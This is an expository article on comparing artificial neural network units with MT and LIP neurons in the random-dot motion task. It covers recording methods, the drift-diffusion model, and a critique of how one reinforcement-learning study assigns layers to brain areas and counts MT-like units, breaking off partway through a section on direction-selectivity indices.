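# Comparing artificial network units with neurons in brain areas MT and LIP

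## The motion task and the neurons recorded during it

The random-dot motion task is a laboratory test of visual decision-making. Some of the dots flickering on a screen move together in one direction while a computer redraws the rest at random, and the subject reports the direction of the net motion. Since the late 1980s, neuroscientists have recorded from single neurons in monkeys trained to perform the task. Much of that work concerns two areas of the cerebral cortex. The middle temporal area (MT) is part of visual cortex, and most of its neurons respond to the direction of motion. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) links vision to the control of gaze, and many of its neurons fire before and during eye movements to particular places. On the usual account, MT neurons represent the evidence available at each instant, and LIP neurons the running total of that evidence, which grows until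 the monkey commits to a choice.

Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks on the same task and searched them for units that behave like one kind of neuron or the other. They usually compare the units with a description of biological responses drawn from a few experiments, in which the experimenters chose neurons with the task in mind.

### Coherence, choice and viewing time

The strength of the motion is measured by its coherence, the percentage of dots that move together. At 100% coherence, all the dots move in the same direction. The monkey chooses between two opposite directions by making a saccade, a quick eye movement, to one of two targets, so guessing is correct 50% of the time. At 0% coherence, there is no net motion and no right answer, and experimenters reward the monkey on a random half of those trials.

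Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, explain why nobody can solve the task by following a single dot. After 45 milliseconds, the computer either plotted a partner for an earlier dot at a fixed offset, which gives an impression of movement, or plotted a dot at a random location. It chose at random each time, so a dot's chance of lasting through N appearances is p to the power N − 1, where p is the coherence written as a proportion. At 10% coherence, only one dot in a hundred lasts through three appearances. The direction can be found only by combining many dots over many moments.

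Pooling over time helps because the signal grows faster than the noise. Suppose one brief sample of the display favours the true direction, on average, by a fifth of the sample's standard deviation. An observer who answers from the sign of that sample is right 58% of the time. Summing 25 independent samples makes the signal 25 times as large but the standard deviation only 5 times as large (the square root of 25), so the two are now equal and the observer is right 84% of the time. Britten and colleagues tested two people and two monkeys with viewing times of up to two seconds, and all four could discriminate weaker motion when they had longer to look. This result is consistent with summing samples, but a subject who waited for one unusually strong sample would also do better with more time.

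Experimenters run the task in two versions. In the fixed-duration version, they decide how long the dots stay on. Shadlen and Newsome (2001), in *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, showed the motion for 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds and then made the monkey wait up to two seconds more before it could move its eyes. The wait separates activity during viewing from activity that goes with the eye movement, but experimenters can't tell when the monkey made up its mind. Huk and Meister (2012), in their review of the LIP work, *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, think the monkey probably decided well before the dots went off on most trials.

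The reaction-time version removes most of that uncertainty by letting the monkey answer whenever it likes. The standard experiment of this kind is Roitman and Shadlen's from 2002. *BioE332 Lecture 2* (Boahen, 2013) reproduces its methods and table of reaction times. The monkeys had little reason to rush, since the reward never came sooner than 800 milliseconds after motion onset for one animal and 1,200 for the other. Even so, they answered in about 410 milliseconds on average at 51.2% coherence, and in about 820 milliseconds at zero coherence.

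### The response in MT

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second. When random dots appear in the part of the visual field that an MT neuron responds to, the neuron fires a burst of spikes and then settles to a sustained rate. Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003) show this pattern beside the LIP response in *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*, and note that the sustained rate depends on both the direction and strength of the motion.

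A neuron's preferred direction is the direction of motion that excites it most, and its null direction is the opposite one. According to Huk and Meister's summary of the recordings, MT firing rises linearly with the coherence of motion in the preferred direction and falls linearly, but less steeply, with the coherence of motion in the null direction.

Not every neuron fits this summary. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1993), in *Responses of neurons in macaque MT to stochastic motion signals*, found an approximately linear relation in many cells, and where the relation curved, it was as likely to bend upward as downward. They also found that the variance of a neuron's response across trials grew as a power of the mean, with an exponent slightly above 1, so a neuron's response varies more when it fires more. Very little of this variation came from chance differences between sets of dots,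 and most of it probably arose in the brain.

In the 1992 experiment, one neuron seldom fired more than 120 spikes in a two-second trial, or about 60 per second, when dots moved in its preferred direction at 12.8% coherence. At 0.8% coherence, its spike counts for the two directions overlapped almost completely, ranging from near zero to about 100 per trial.

Britten and colleagues used such counts to measure how well a neuron discriminates between the two directions. Their rule compares one count from a preferred-direction trial with one from a null-direction trial and assigns the larger to the preferred direction. For the example neuron, this rule is right 99% of the time at 12.8% coherence and 51% of the time at 0.8%. It reaches 82% correct, the usual definition of threshold, at 4.4% coherence, while the monkey needed 6.1% on the same trials. Over all 216 neurons, the geometric mean of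 the ratio of neural to behavioural threshold was 1.19, so a typical MT neuron was nearly as sensitive as the animal it was recorded from.

This comparison uses all the spikes from two seconds of viewing. The neuron's own rate stays roughly flat during that time, and it is the experimenter who does the adding when the spikes are counted up. If the monkey adds up the evidence too, the total has to be held somewhere else. (Lesions and electrical stimulation had already shown that monkeys rely on MT for these judgements.)

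### The response in LIP

An LIP neuron's response field is the part of space in which a stimulus or a planned eye movement changes its firing. Shadlen and Newsome put one choice target inside the recorded neuron's response field and the other well outside it, and the dots were also outside it. Deciding on one direction of motion therefore meant planning to look into the response field, and deciding on the opposite direction meant planning to look away from it.

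The recordings came from 104 LIP neurons in two monkeys. About 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared, the average firing rate began to rise on trials that would end in a saccade into the response field and to fall on the others. With strong motion, one example neuron fired at a mean rate of 39.2 spikes per second for choices into the field and 13.9 for choices away from it. With no coherent motion, its rates still differed between the two choices, at 32.4 and 17.5. Across the population, coherence had a modest effect. Between 0.5 and 1 second into viewing, going from the weakest to the strongest motion raised the rate by 2.7 spikes per second when the motion was toward the response field and lowered it by 4.2 when the motion was away from it.

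Error trials help separate the effect of the monkey's choice from that of the motion on the screen. At 12.8% coherence, another of Shadlen and Newsome's neurons fired at 40.2 spikes per second when the motion was toward its field and the monkey chose the target there, and at 15.0 when both motion and choice were in the opposite direction. On error trials the rates were in between, at 26.9 and 25.3, so choice and stimulus influenced this cell about equally. To a first approximation, a purely sensory neuron's firing would have depended on the motion alone, and the firing of a neuron that only specified the coming eye movement would have depended on the choice.

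The standard figures for the ramp come from the reaction-time experiment, in which Roitman and Shadlen recorded 54 LIP neurons, again in two monkeys. About 90 milliseconds after motion onset, the average rate dipped and recovered in the same way at every coherence. If the monkey was going to choose the target in the response field, the rate then climbed faster for stronger motion, with a slope of 21.5 spikes per second per second at 0% coherence and 88.8 at 51.2%. Over 200 milliseconds, those slopes raise the rate by about 4 and 18 spikes per second, respectively. If the monkey was going to choose the other target, the rate declined, also faster for stronger motion, but less linearly.

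The level that the firing rate reaches is as important to the standard account as how fast it climbs. Between 70 and 30 milliseconds before a saccade into the response field, the average rate was about 69 spikes per second at every coherence, though it reached that level faster on easy trials than on hard ones. There was no such common level before saccades to the other target. The natural interpretation is that a decision ends when the neurons for the winning target reach a fixed rate, whatever the rate of the neurons for the losing target at that moment.

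The same neurons responded differently in the two versions of the task. In 38 cells that Roitman and Shadlen tested in both, firing during motion viewing was 13.8 spikes per second higher in the reaction-time version on trials that ended with a choice into the field. Anyone matching an artificial unit to "the LIP response" therefore has to specify the version. The curves are also averages over many trials, and an average can ramp smoothly even when firing jumps on single trials. Later studies have tested this possibility by recording many LIP neurons at once.

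### The drift-diffusion model

The LIP curves look strikingly like the central quantity in a theory that psychologists already had. In the drift-diffusion model, which Huk and Meister trace to Roger Ratcliff, a decision variable x starts at zero and changes a little at every instant. In steps of one millisecond:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + kC + ε

Here C is coherence as a proportion, positive for one direction and negative for the other. The subject's sensitivity is k, and ε is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The term kC + ε is the momentary evidence, and x is the accumulated evidence. The process stops when x reaches an upper bound B, for one choice, or a lower bound −B, for the other. A higher bound makes decisions slower and more accurate.

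To a close approximation, when C is above zero, the chance of a correct choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−2kCB)) and the mean time to reach a bound is (B / kC) × tanh(kCB) milliseconds. When C is zero, the mean time is B² milliseconds. Reaction time also includes the time it takes for signals to reach the decision stage and for the eyes to start moving, which Mazurek and colleagues put at about 300 milliseconds in total.

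With k = 0.4 and B = 23, each millisecond at 6.4% coherence adds 0.0256 to the variable on average. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so it dominates for a long while. The variable reaches a bound after 475 milliseconds on average, giving a reaction time of 775 milliseconds, and it reaches the correct bound 76% of the time. At 51.2% coherence, the average step is eight times as large and the decision takes only 112 milliseconds. The table compares the model with the monkeys' results from the slides. The reaction times are for choices of the target in the response field (correct choices, where there was a correct answer), and the accuracies come from the trial counts for both targets.

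| Coherence | Reaction time, model | Reaction time, monkeys | Correct, model | Correct, monkeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 829 ms | 824 ms | – | – |
| 3.2% | 814 ms | 795 ms | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| 6.4% | 775 ms | 759 ms | 76.5% | 77.7% |
| 12.8% | 671 ms | 672 ms | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| 25.6% | 521 ms | 532 ms | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 51.2% | 412 ms | 409 ms | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The reaction times at the top and bottom of the table are enough to set B and k. The model then predicts the other reaction times and all of the accuracies without further adjustment, which is a large part of its appeal. However, with fixed bounds it also predicts that errors take as long as correct choices at the same coherence, and the monkeys' errors took longer. For choices into the response field at 6.4% coherence, errors took 838 milliseconds and correct choices took 759.

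Mazurek and colleagues connected the model to the two brain areas by simulating neurons in both. They simulated two pools of MT neurons with opposite preferred directions. Two pools of simulated LIP neurons, one for each target, added up the difference between the MT pools' average firing rates over time and raced to a threshold. The researchers adjusted only the height of the threshold to fit the monkeys' accuracy. The fitted threshold was 55 spikes per second, 15 above the simulated starting rate, which corresponds to a surplus of about three spikes per neuron in the winning MT pool. The simulation reproduced the monkeys' choices and many features of the recordings.

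So adding up MT signals is enough to produce responses like those in LIP, but this doesn't show that LIP does the adding. Huk and Meister stress that LIP activity could mirror the decision variable even if another area computed it and passed it on. They argue that very little is known about what drives LIP neurons or how other areas use their output.

### How experimenters choose the neurons

In the MT recordings, Britten and colleagues fit the stimulus to each neuron. They mapped the part of the visual field to which the neuron responded, matched the patch of dots to its size and location, and set the speed and axis of motion to the neuron's preferences. Speeds ranged from 0.4 to 28.4 degrees of visual angle per second, and patches from 2.5 to 20 degrees across. The monkey then judged that stimulus. The monkeys had needed months of extra training to perform well under so many conditions.

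The experimenters screened 569 neurons and kept 216. They lost most of the others because the electrode lost the cell before the measurements were complete. They deliberately excluded a minority that responded too weakly to dots or did not distinguish the two directions. According to the experimenters, few neurons failed on direction, and the spread of direction selectivity in the final sample looked like that in random samples of MT. The cells are therefore fairly representative of the area. The conditions are much less representative, because each neuron was tested with close to the best stimulus for it. With a single fixed display, many of the neurons would have responded weakly or not at all.

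Researchers chose LIP neurons by how they responded. Shadlen and Newsome used a delayed eye-movement task with no moving dots. A target appeared, and the monkey kept its gaze on a central spot for up to two seconds before looking at the target. They looked for neurons that kept firing through the delay. In nearly all cases, they also switched the target off after a fifth of a second to make sure the neurons were not just responding to something visible. Roitman and Shadlen chose their neurons in much the same way. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, a later study of 70 neurons, required spatially selective firing both when the target appeared and at the time of the saccade, and sustained firing while the monkey remembered the target's location. The experimenter judged both criteria by eye when each neuron was found.

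A neuron that keeps firing for a second or two without a visual stimulus is a good candidate for holding a running total, so this screening was a sensible way to look for accumulation. Because the neurons were selected this way, the samples cannot show how common accumulation is in LIP. In their first account of the work, Shadlen and Newsome wrote of "a subset of LIP neurons". The screening also did not guarantee the result. Four of the 104 neurons in the 2001 sample passed it but showed no sign of the monkey's choice until the dots had disappeared.

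Some of the chosen cells also weakly preferred one direction of motion even when there was no decision to make. When 93 of them were tested with strong motion and no targets, they fired about 3 spikes per second more for motion toward the response field than for motion away from it, which is close to half the effect of coherence during the task. So even among selected neurons, the distinction between an area that senses motion and an area that adds it up is a matter of degree.

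Textbook curves are averages over cells chosen this way, with a choice target placed where each cell responds. More recent work samples LIP far more broadly and has to deal with much more variety among the neurons. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, for example, covers 3,566 neurons from 31 sessions.

### Units and layers

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which has one number, its activation, at each time step. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network as a whole does the task well. Unlike a firing rate, an activation has no natural scale in spikes per second, can be negative in some kinds of unit, and does not vary from trial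 to trial unless the designer adds noise or the stimulus itself varies.

The network's units are arranged in layers, and two kinds of layer matter here. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it detects a local pattern wherever that pattern occurs. If its input is a single video frame, the pattern can only be spatial. If its input is two or more successive frames, the pattern can be a displacement, so a unit can respond to motion, but its response depends only on those frames.

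A recurrent layer also receives its own activity from the previous time step. If a recurrent unit feeds back to itself with a weight of 1 and receives inputs of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 in turn, its activations are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the running sum of the inputs. With a feedback weight of 0.5, half of the old total is lost at each step, so the activations are 0.2, 0 and 0.3. With a weight of 0, the unit repeats its input. Recurrence makes accumulation possible, but whether a particular unit accumulates depends on the weights set by training.

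## Deciding which units stand for which area

An experimenter who records from a neuron can use anatomy to decide which area it belongs to. De Lafuente, Jazayeri and Shadlen (2015), in *Representation of Accumulating Evidence for a Decision in Two Parietal Areas*, used brain scans to find the two banks of a fold in the parietal cortex, then checked how the neurons there responded. Neurons on one bank fired strongly when the monkey moved its eyes, and the experimenters counted them as LIP. Neurons on the other bank fired when the monkey moved its arm but responded little to eye movements, and the experimenters assigned them to the neighbouring medial intraparietal area (MIP).

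Response properties can also help locate a border between areas. Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, passed a long probe through several visual areas in one monkey. The part of the visual field that drove the neurons shifted gradually with depth, then jumped at about 3 millimetres. At the same depth, the neurons became more selective for the direction of motion. Trautmann and colleagues took this to be the point where the probe left V4 and entered either MT or its neighbour MST.

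A unit in an artificial network has a place in the order of layers but no anatomical location. Researchers have to decide which brain area it stands for, and how they decide affects what they can conclude from a later match between the unit and neurons in that area.

### Areas built in by hand

The most direct way is to define the areas in the model. Mazurek and colleagues did this in their simulation, with 100 neurons in each pool and MT firing rates based on real recordings. They defined the LIP pools as integrators, so the ramp in LIP activity is an assumption of the model. The test is whether that assumption leads to the right choices and reaction times.

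The model in *Neural Dynamics Model of Visual Decision-Making* (Su, Cai and colleagues, 2024) takes the video itself as input, and its connections produce the ramp. It has four stages: the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye; the primary visual cortex (V1); MT; and LIP. The LGN stage contains 10,000 "ON" neurons and 10,000 "OFF" neurons, and the ON neurons respond about 10 milliseconds later than the OFF neurons. Each of the 5,000 V1 neurons receives input from an adjacent pair, one ON and one OFF. Because of the lag, its response depends on which of the two the moving dot reaches first. The ON neuron is on the left in one half of the V1 population and on the right in the other half, so the two halves prefer opposite directions.

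Each half of V1 drives its own group of 400 MT neurons, which gather signals from a larger part of the image. The MT groups drive two groups of 300 LIP neurons. LIP neurons excite others in their own group more strongly than those in the other group, and both groups excite a shared pool of 500 inhibitory neurons that suppresses them both. If one group becomes slightly more active than the other, the difference therefore grows until that group dominates.

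In Su and colleagues' model, MT activity rose with coherence and then stayed level, while LIP activity ramped up, faster for stronger motion. They copied the LIP stage from an earlier circuit designed to integrate its inputs, so the ramps were almost certain to appear there. The result still shows that spiking neurons wired this way can turn a video of dots into an LIP-like ramp.

### Areas assigned after training

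Researchers can train a network first and then look for the layer that best predicts the activity of each brain area. This is common in work on object recognition. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes an influential 2015 example, in which Güçlü and van Gerven compared an image-recognition network with human brain scans. The lower layers corresponded to early visual areas and the deeper layers to later ones. Brain-Score, a benchmark for such comparisons, also uses the best-matching layer for each region. This method always selects a layer, even when none matches well.

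Most of this research concerns the ventral stream, the visual pathway for recognising objects. MT belongs to the dorsal stream. *STSBench*, which presents a large set of recordings from the dorsal stream, reports that comparatively few studies have tested neurons there with natural videos.

Networks that make decisions can be matched to the brain in the same way. Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (*A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making*, 2023) trained a recurrent network with three "areas" to report the dominant colour of a checkerboard. They compared the population activity in each area with recordings from monkeys. The first area most resembled dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and the third most resembled dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to plan arm movements. The researchers did not train the network to match the recordings, but they did base the sparse connections between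 its areas on anatomy.

Kleinman and colleagues also report a large mismatch. Activity common to all conditions made up 82% and 86% of the variance in the two cortical areas, but less than half in the corresponding parts of the network. They removed this common component before measuring the resemblance. The assignment of units to areas can still be right, but it is based only on the activity that remained.

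Researchers can also group units by what they respond to rather than by layer. Wu, Zhou and Bi (2025), in *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making*, divided a recurrent network into modules, some of which received the motion and others the colours of the choice targets. They matched these modules to LIP neurons whose response fields covered the motion or the targets, respectively, so several modules corresponded to a single brain area. When they placed the moving dots inside each monkey neuron's response field, 104 of 194 visually responsive LIP neurons were selective for direction. Direction selectivity alone therefore cannot establish that a unit corresponds to MT rather than LIP.

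Grouping units by their responses can also lead to a circular argument. If a unit is labeled LIP-like because its activity ramps, the ramp can't then serve as evidence that the network contains something like LIP.

### The Wispinski network

Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, assigned areas by layer according to each layer's role, without fitting anything to recordings. Their networks are agents that choose actions and learn from the rewards that follow. The agents perform the reaction-time version of the random-dot motion task on 55 × 55-pixel images, with seven dots per frame and 60 frames per second.

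At every step, the network takes in the latest four frames. It applies 64 filters to them, each covering 5 × 5 pixels and all four frames, and sets negative results to zero. This gives 64 maps of 55 × 55 values. The network then adds up the values in each map, and Wispinski and colleagues treat the 64 sums as the network's MT-like units. Rideaux and Welchman had stacked frames in the same way in MotionNet, an earlier network that reproduced several properties of MT.

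The 64 sums go into a recurrent layer of 128 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, along with two signals for whether the task is on or off, the agent's previous action and its previous reward. Each LSTM unit has an internal memory c and an output h, which change at every time step t:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Here g is the proposed new content, between −1 and 1. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old memory the unit keeps, how much new content it lets in and how much of the result it passes on. The network computes all four from its current input and the layer's previous outputs. The gate f acts like the feedback weight in a simple recurrent unit, but can change from step to step. If it stays at 0.9, an old entry loses half its weight in six to seven steps. The tanh function keeps the output between −1 and 1, so the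 output levels off even if the memory keeps growing.

Another 128 units receive the output of the LSTM layer and pass it to two branches. The actor branch gives the probabilities of the actions "left", "right" and "wait". The critic branch predicts future reward.

| Part of the network | Size | Memory | Assigned area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional maps | 64 maps of 55 × 55 | Four frames | None |
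| Sums of the maps | 64 units | Four frames | MT |
| LSTM layer | 128 units | Up to a whole trial | LIP |
| Fully connected layer | 128 units | None of its own | None |
| Actor | 64 units, 3 outputs | None of its own | None |
| Critic | 64 units, 1 output | None of its own | None |

The agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer while the dots are moving, and 0 for a wrong answer or for waiting. Answering before or after the motion changes the reward by 0.1. Wispinski and colleagues print this value once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, but it is presumably a penalty. As in the monkey experiments, the agent gets its reward on a random half of the trials with no coherent motion.

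The agent was trained without reference to neurons, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent runs 16 copies of the task for 256 steps each, then adjusts its weights. The adjustment makes an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than the critic had predicted, and less likely if it led to less. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round, initially 20%, so that a lucky batch of trials doesn't undo what the agent has learned.

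Wispinski and colleagues trained ten agents that differed only in their random starting point, then froze the weights and tested each agent on 500 trials per coherence and direction. The agents were faster and more accurate when the motion was stronger, and they failed to answer on only 0.35% of trials. Their average accuracy was 93.3%, which presumably excludes trials with no coherent motion. An agent can only get about 50% of those right, so even with perfect accuracy at the other six coherence levels it would average only 92.9%.

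By comparison, Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys averaged 87% over the five nonzero coherences they saw. If they had also seen 100% coherence, as the agents did, and scored perfectly on it, they would have averaged about 89%. The displays differ too much for a close comparison, but the agents are certainly not worse at their task than the monkeys are at theirs. The agents also did better than a hand-built motion detector that added up three samples of evidence and was right 89.1% of the time.

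The agents trade speed for accuracy according to their discount rate, γ, a number just below 1. A reward n steps away is worth γⁿ times its full value. Suppose an agent would be right 80% of the time if it answered now and 90% of the time if it waited ten more steps. With γ at 0.99, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.81, so it should wait. With γ at 0.98, waiting is worth only 0.74, so it should answer at once.

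The trained agents followed this pattern. Those with higher discount rates were slower and more accurate, and changing the rate did not bias them toward either direction. However, each agent had one discount rate throughout training, so the trade-off appears between agents, whereas a person can switch between favoring speed and favoring accuracy from one block of trials to the next when an experimenter asks.

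Wispinski and colleagues call the two layers "rough analogues" of MT and LIP. They make their claim at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps of a computation and leaves open how cells carry them out. They deliberately omit properties such as the variability of spike counts. The agents also have no neural noise and no delays in sensing or movement, and Wispinski and colleagues say this is why the agents have short response times and low variability.

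### What the architecture settles before training

The MT-like units can't accumulate evidence for longer than four frames, whatever training does to their weights. The test displays, like those in many monkey experiments, use three interleaved sets of dots, so a dot from the first frame next appears, moved or redrawn, in the fourth. Four frames therefore contain just one displacement, so in these displays the units can represent only momentary evidence.

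The architecture also guarantees the flat time course typical of MT. The statistics of the display don't change while the coherence stays the same, so an MT-like unit's average activity over all trials has to be constant after the first four frames. It is worth testing whether the unit distinguishes left from right and whether its activity rises in proportion to coherence, because the architecture guarantees neither.

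The LSTM layer is the only part of the network that can carry evidence from one window of frames to the next. The layer receives the agent's previous action as an input, which could in principle serve as a memory, but that action is always "wait" while the agent is watching the dots. An agent that adds up evidence over hundreds of milliseconds must therefore keep the running total in the LSTM layer. Whether it keeps a running total depends on its training, and agents trained only on noiseless motion apparently made little use of one. The designers fixed the total's location when they chose the architecture, so the finding that the early units are steady and the later ones ramp can't show that the network discovered the brain's division of labour between MT and LIP.

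The layers after the LSTM have no memory of their own, but they receive its output at every step, so their activity can ramp whenever that output does. Judged by their responses alone, some units in the fully connected layer or the actor might also qualify as LIP-like. Wispinski and colleagues do not assign these layers to any brain area.

Summing each map over space removes response fields. The designers did this because the task depends on the overall motion, not on motion at any one place. Each sum combines 3,025 local detectors across the map, so every MT-like unit responds to the whole display. An MT neuron responds to a patch of the display, and Britten and colleagues had to fit the dots to each neuron's patch. In the wiring that Su and colleagues use, local motion detectors belong to V1 and pooling over space happens on the way to MT. By that standard, the maps before summing are closer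 to V1.

The loss matters more for LIP, because experimenters identify LIP neurons by their response fields. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, for example, the key neurons have response fields that contain one of the choice targets, so the experimenters can use a response field's location to tell which choice the neuron should favour. The agent's image contains no targets, and "left" and "right" are just two of its outputs. Researchers can therefore tell which choice an LSTM unit favours only from its activity during decisions, which is the same activity they need to compare with LIP. They also can't screen the units with the delayed eye-movement task that was used to select the monkeys' neurons, because the agent has no target to remember.

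### Why LIP in particular

Even if the LSTM layer accumulates evidence just as LIP neurons appear to, it might equally well stand for another part of the brain. Mazurek and colleagues named the prefrontal cortex and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control gaze, as other places where neurons represent the monkey's decision in this task. *Frontal eye field and caudate neurons make different contributions to reward-biased perceptual decisions* describes recordings from 149 neurons in the frontal eye field, a part of the frontal cortex that controls gaze, and 140 in the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain. One frontal eye field neuron closely matched the textbook description of an LIP neuron. Its activity rose when the targets appeared, dipped after motion onset, climbed gradually as the monkey watched the dots and peaked in a burst at the saccade.

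*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence and changes of mind* reports similar results in humans. Of 102 channels recorded from inside the brain, 41 showed activity that rose more steeply before faster decisions. Every region examined contained such channels, so by this measure a ramp in activity is very weak evidence of location.

There is some evidence that LIP does its own accumulating rather than only passing on a total computed elsewhere. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* reaches this conclusion from the premise that an area that only inherited the total would be unlikely to show the earlier stages of the computation. That would make LIP a reasonable counterpart for a recurrent layer, but it would not rule out the other areas.

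The network also combines steps that the brain may divide between structures. Simultaneous recordings in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* link sudden rises in LIP activity to bursts in the superior colliculus and suggest that the colliculus applies the threshold that ends the decision. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* mentions, as an extension, a hand-built model in which a separate colliculus circuit fires a burst to trigger the saccade. In the Wispinski agents, the actor turns the running total into an action, so it might be the closest counterpart to the colliculus.

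The case for LIP is weakest when the decision leads to an arm movement. De Lafuente and colleagues trained two monkeys to report the direction of the dots with their eyes in some blocks of trials and with a hand in others. Neurons in MIP ramped up or down at a rate that depended on coherence when the monkeys answered by hand, but responded much more weakly when they answered with their eyes. LIP neurons ramped in both cases. On reach trials, the MIP signal appeared about 142 milliseconds after motion onset, about 70 milliseconds before the LIP signal. So LIP was not the only area active during decisions about reaching, and it was probably not the first to become active.

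Other work ties LIP more closely to eye movements. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that LIP is mostly specific to eye movements when monkeys are free to choose either option. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* summarises a common view that decisions form in the areas that control the action: LIP and the frontal eye field for gaze, MIP and dorsal premotor cortex for reaching. Recordings in *Laminar differences in decision-related neural activity in dorsal premotor cortex* support this view for dorsal premotor cortex, where firing rates varied as the decision formed.

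Wispinski and colleagues trained a second set of agents to answer by moving a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The recurrent layer has the same size and position as in the first set, and they report similar activity in it. They apply the LIP label only to the agents that answer with saccades. This is sensible because, judging by the monkey evidence, MIP or dorsal premotor cortex would be at least as good a counterpart for the arm agent's recurrent layer.

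A ramp is also harder to interpret in the arm agent. Its recurrent layer receives the angles and velocities of the joints and the distance from the fingertip to each target. The agent can move the arm after only four frames of motion, so a unit's activity could ramp only because the arm is getting closer to a target. De Lafuente and colleagues avoided this problem by making the monkeys keep their hand and eyes still until the dots disappeared.

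### Layers, units and time steps

Treating a layer as an area assumes that the area does one job, but LIP neurons can do different jobs during the same task. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* found that when monkeys had to make one eye movement to report when they had decided and another to report what they had decided, largely separate groups of LIP neurons carried the two kinds of information. The Wispinski network also sends visual signals only from the MT-like units to the LSTM layer, whereas Kleinman and colleagues included feedback between the areas of their network because cortical areas have it.

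The second assumption is that a unit corresponds to a neuron. An MT-like unit gives the same output every time it sees the same four frames, whereas a real MT neuron's response varies, and most of that variability arises in the brain. Because the unit sums thousands of detectors and adds no noise, it may be more like the average of one of Mazurek and colleagues' pools than any single cell in it. This affects any comparison that counts units, because the numbers of sums (64) and LSTM units (128) are design choices, and a percentage of them is not directly comparable to a percentage of recorded neurons.

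Finally, someone has to convert time steps into milliseconds. Wispinski and colleagues trained some agents to act once per video frame, or every 17 milliseconds, and others to act three times per frame, or every 5.6 milliseconds, which gives a finer view of their activity. An LSTM unit that keeps 90% of its memory at each step loses half of it in about 110 milliseconds in the slower agents and in about 37 in the faster ones. (Su and colleagues use steps of 2 milliseconds, and their neurons have time constants taken from biology, so the conversion is less arbitrary there.)

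The discount rate is 0.99 per step for both kinds of agent, so a reward delayed by one second keeps 55% of its value for the slower agents but only 16% for the faster ones. The faster agents were therefore under much greater pressure to answer quickly. Wispinski and colleagues report that the results did not differ qualitatively between the two, but the accuracy of 93.3% comes from the slower agents, while the published counts of MT-like and LIP-like units come from the faster ones.

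## Testing units for MT-like responses

According to the published count, 75% of the units that stand for MT in the Wispinski agents respond like MT neurons. This figure depends on the selectivity criterion, the statistical rule for deciding whether a unit responds to a variable. Physiologists have stricter criteria for MT neurons, and some researchers have applied them to other artificial networks.

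### Regression on coherence

Wispinski and colleagues took each unit's activity at a single moment while the dots were moving. They fitted a straight line to its mean activity as a function of coherence, separately for leftward and rightward motion. If the slope for a direction differed from zero at p < 0.05, they counted the unit as selective for that direction. On average over ten agents, 4.2% of the units were selective for leftward motion only, 7.5% for rightward motion only, 63.3% for both and 25.0% for neither. The 75% they report includes every unit with at least one significant slope.

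Three invented units illustrate the problem with the large group labelled "both". Each unit's activity changes linearly between the values in the table, with little noise.

| Unit | No coherent motion | 100% leftward | 100% rightward | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 14 | 30 | Both |
| B | 20 | 28 | 28 | Both |
| C | 20 | 20 | 28 | Rightward only |

Like a typical MT neuron that prefers rightward motion, Unit A has slopes of opposite sign for the two directions. Unit B responds to coherence regardless of direction, so its activity indicates the strength of the motion but not its direction. Both units have two significant slopes, so the rule gives them the same label.

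The agents contain units of both kinds. Wispinski and colleagues' main example is like A, and their supplement includes one like B, "selective for both motion directions in the same way". They do not report how many of the 63.3% are of each kind, so the 75% measures sensitivity to coherence, not direction selectivity. Some units must distinguish left from right, because the agents have no other view of the dots, but two would be enough. The hand-built detector they used for comparison has one leftward and one rightward filter, and it gets 80.3% of trials right from a single sample.

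Unit C distinguishes the two directions, although less well than A. Its label, "selective for one direction only", is less reliable than it seems, because a unit whose slopes have p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 gets the same label even if the two slopes are almost identical.

A single regression of activity on signed coherence, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward, would separate the three units. As signed coherence goes from fully leftward through zero to fully rightward, A's activity goes from 14 to 20 to 30, C's from 20 to 20 to 28, and B's from 28 to 20 to 28. The fitted slopes are 8 for A, 4 for C and 0 for B. The size of the slope matters as well as its p-value, because a mean over 500 trials is so precise that even a very small slope can be significant.

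Wispinski and colleagues also found that their example unit's activity was normally distributed across trials with the same coherence and direction, and they liken this to recordings from MT. This is weak evidence of a resemblance, because the unit adds up the effects of many dots, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution whatever the unit responds to.

### Tuning for direction and speed

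Physiologists measure direction selectivity more directly. A common index, given in *Development of visual motion integration involves coordination of multiple cortical stages*, compares the response to the preferred direction, R(P), with the response to the opposite one, R(N):

DSI = 1 − R(N) / R(P)

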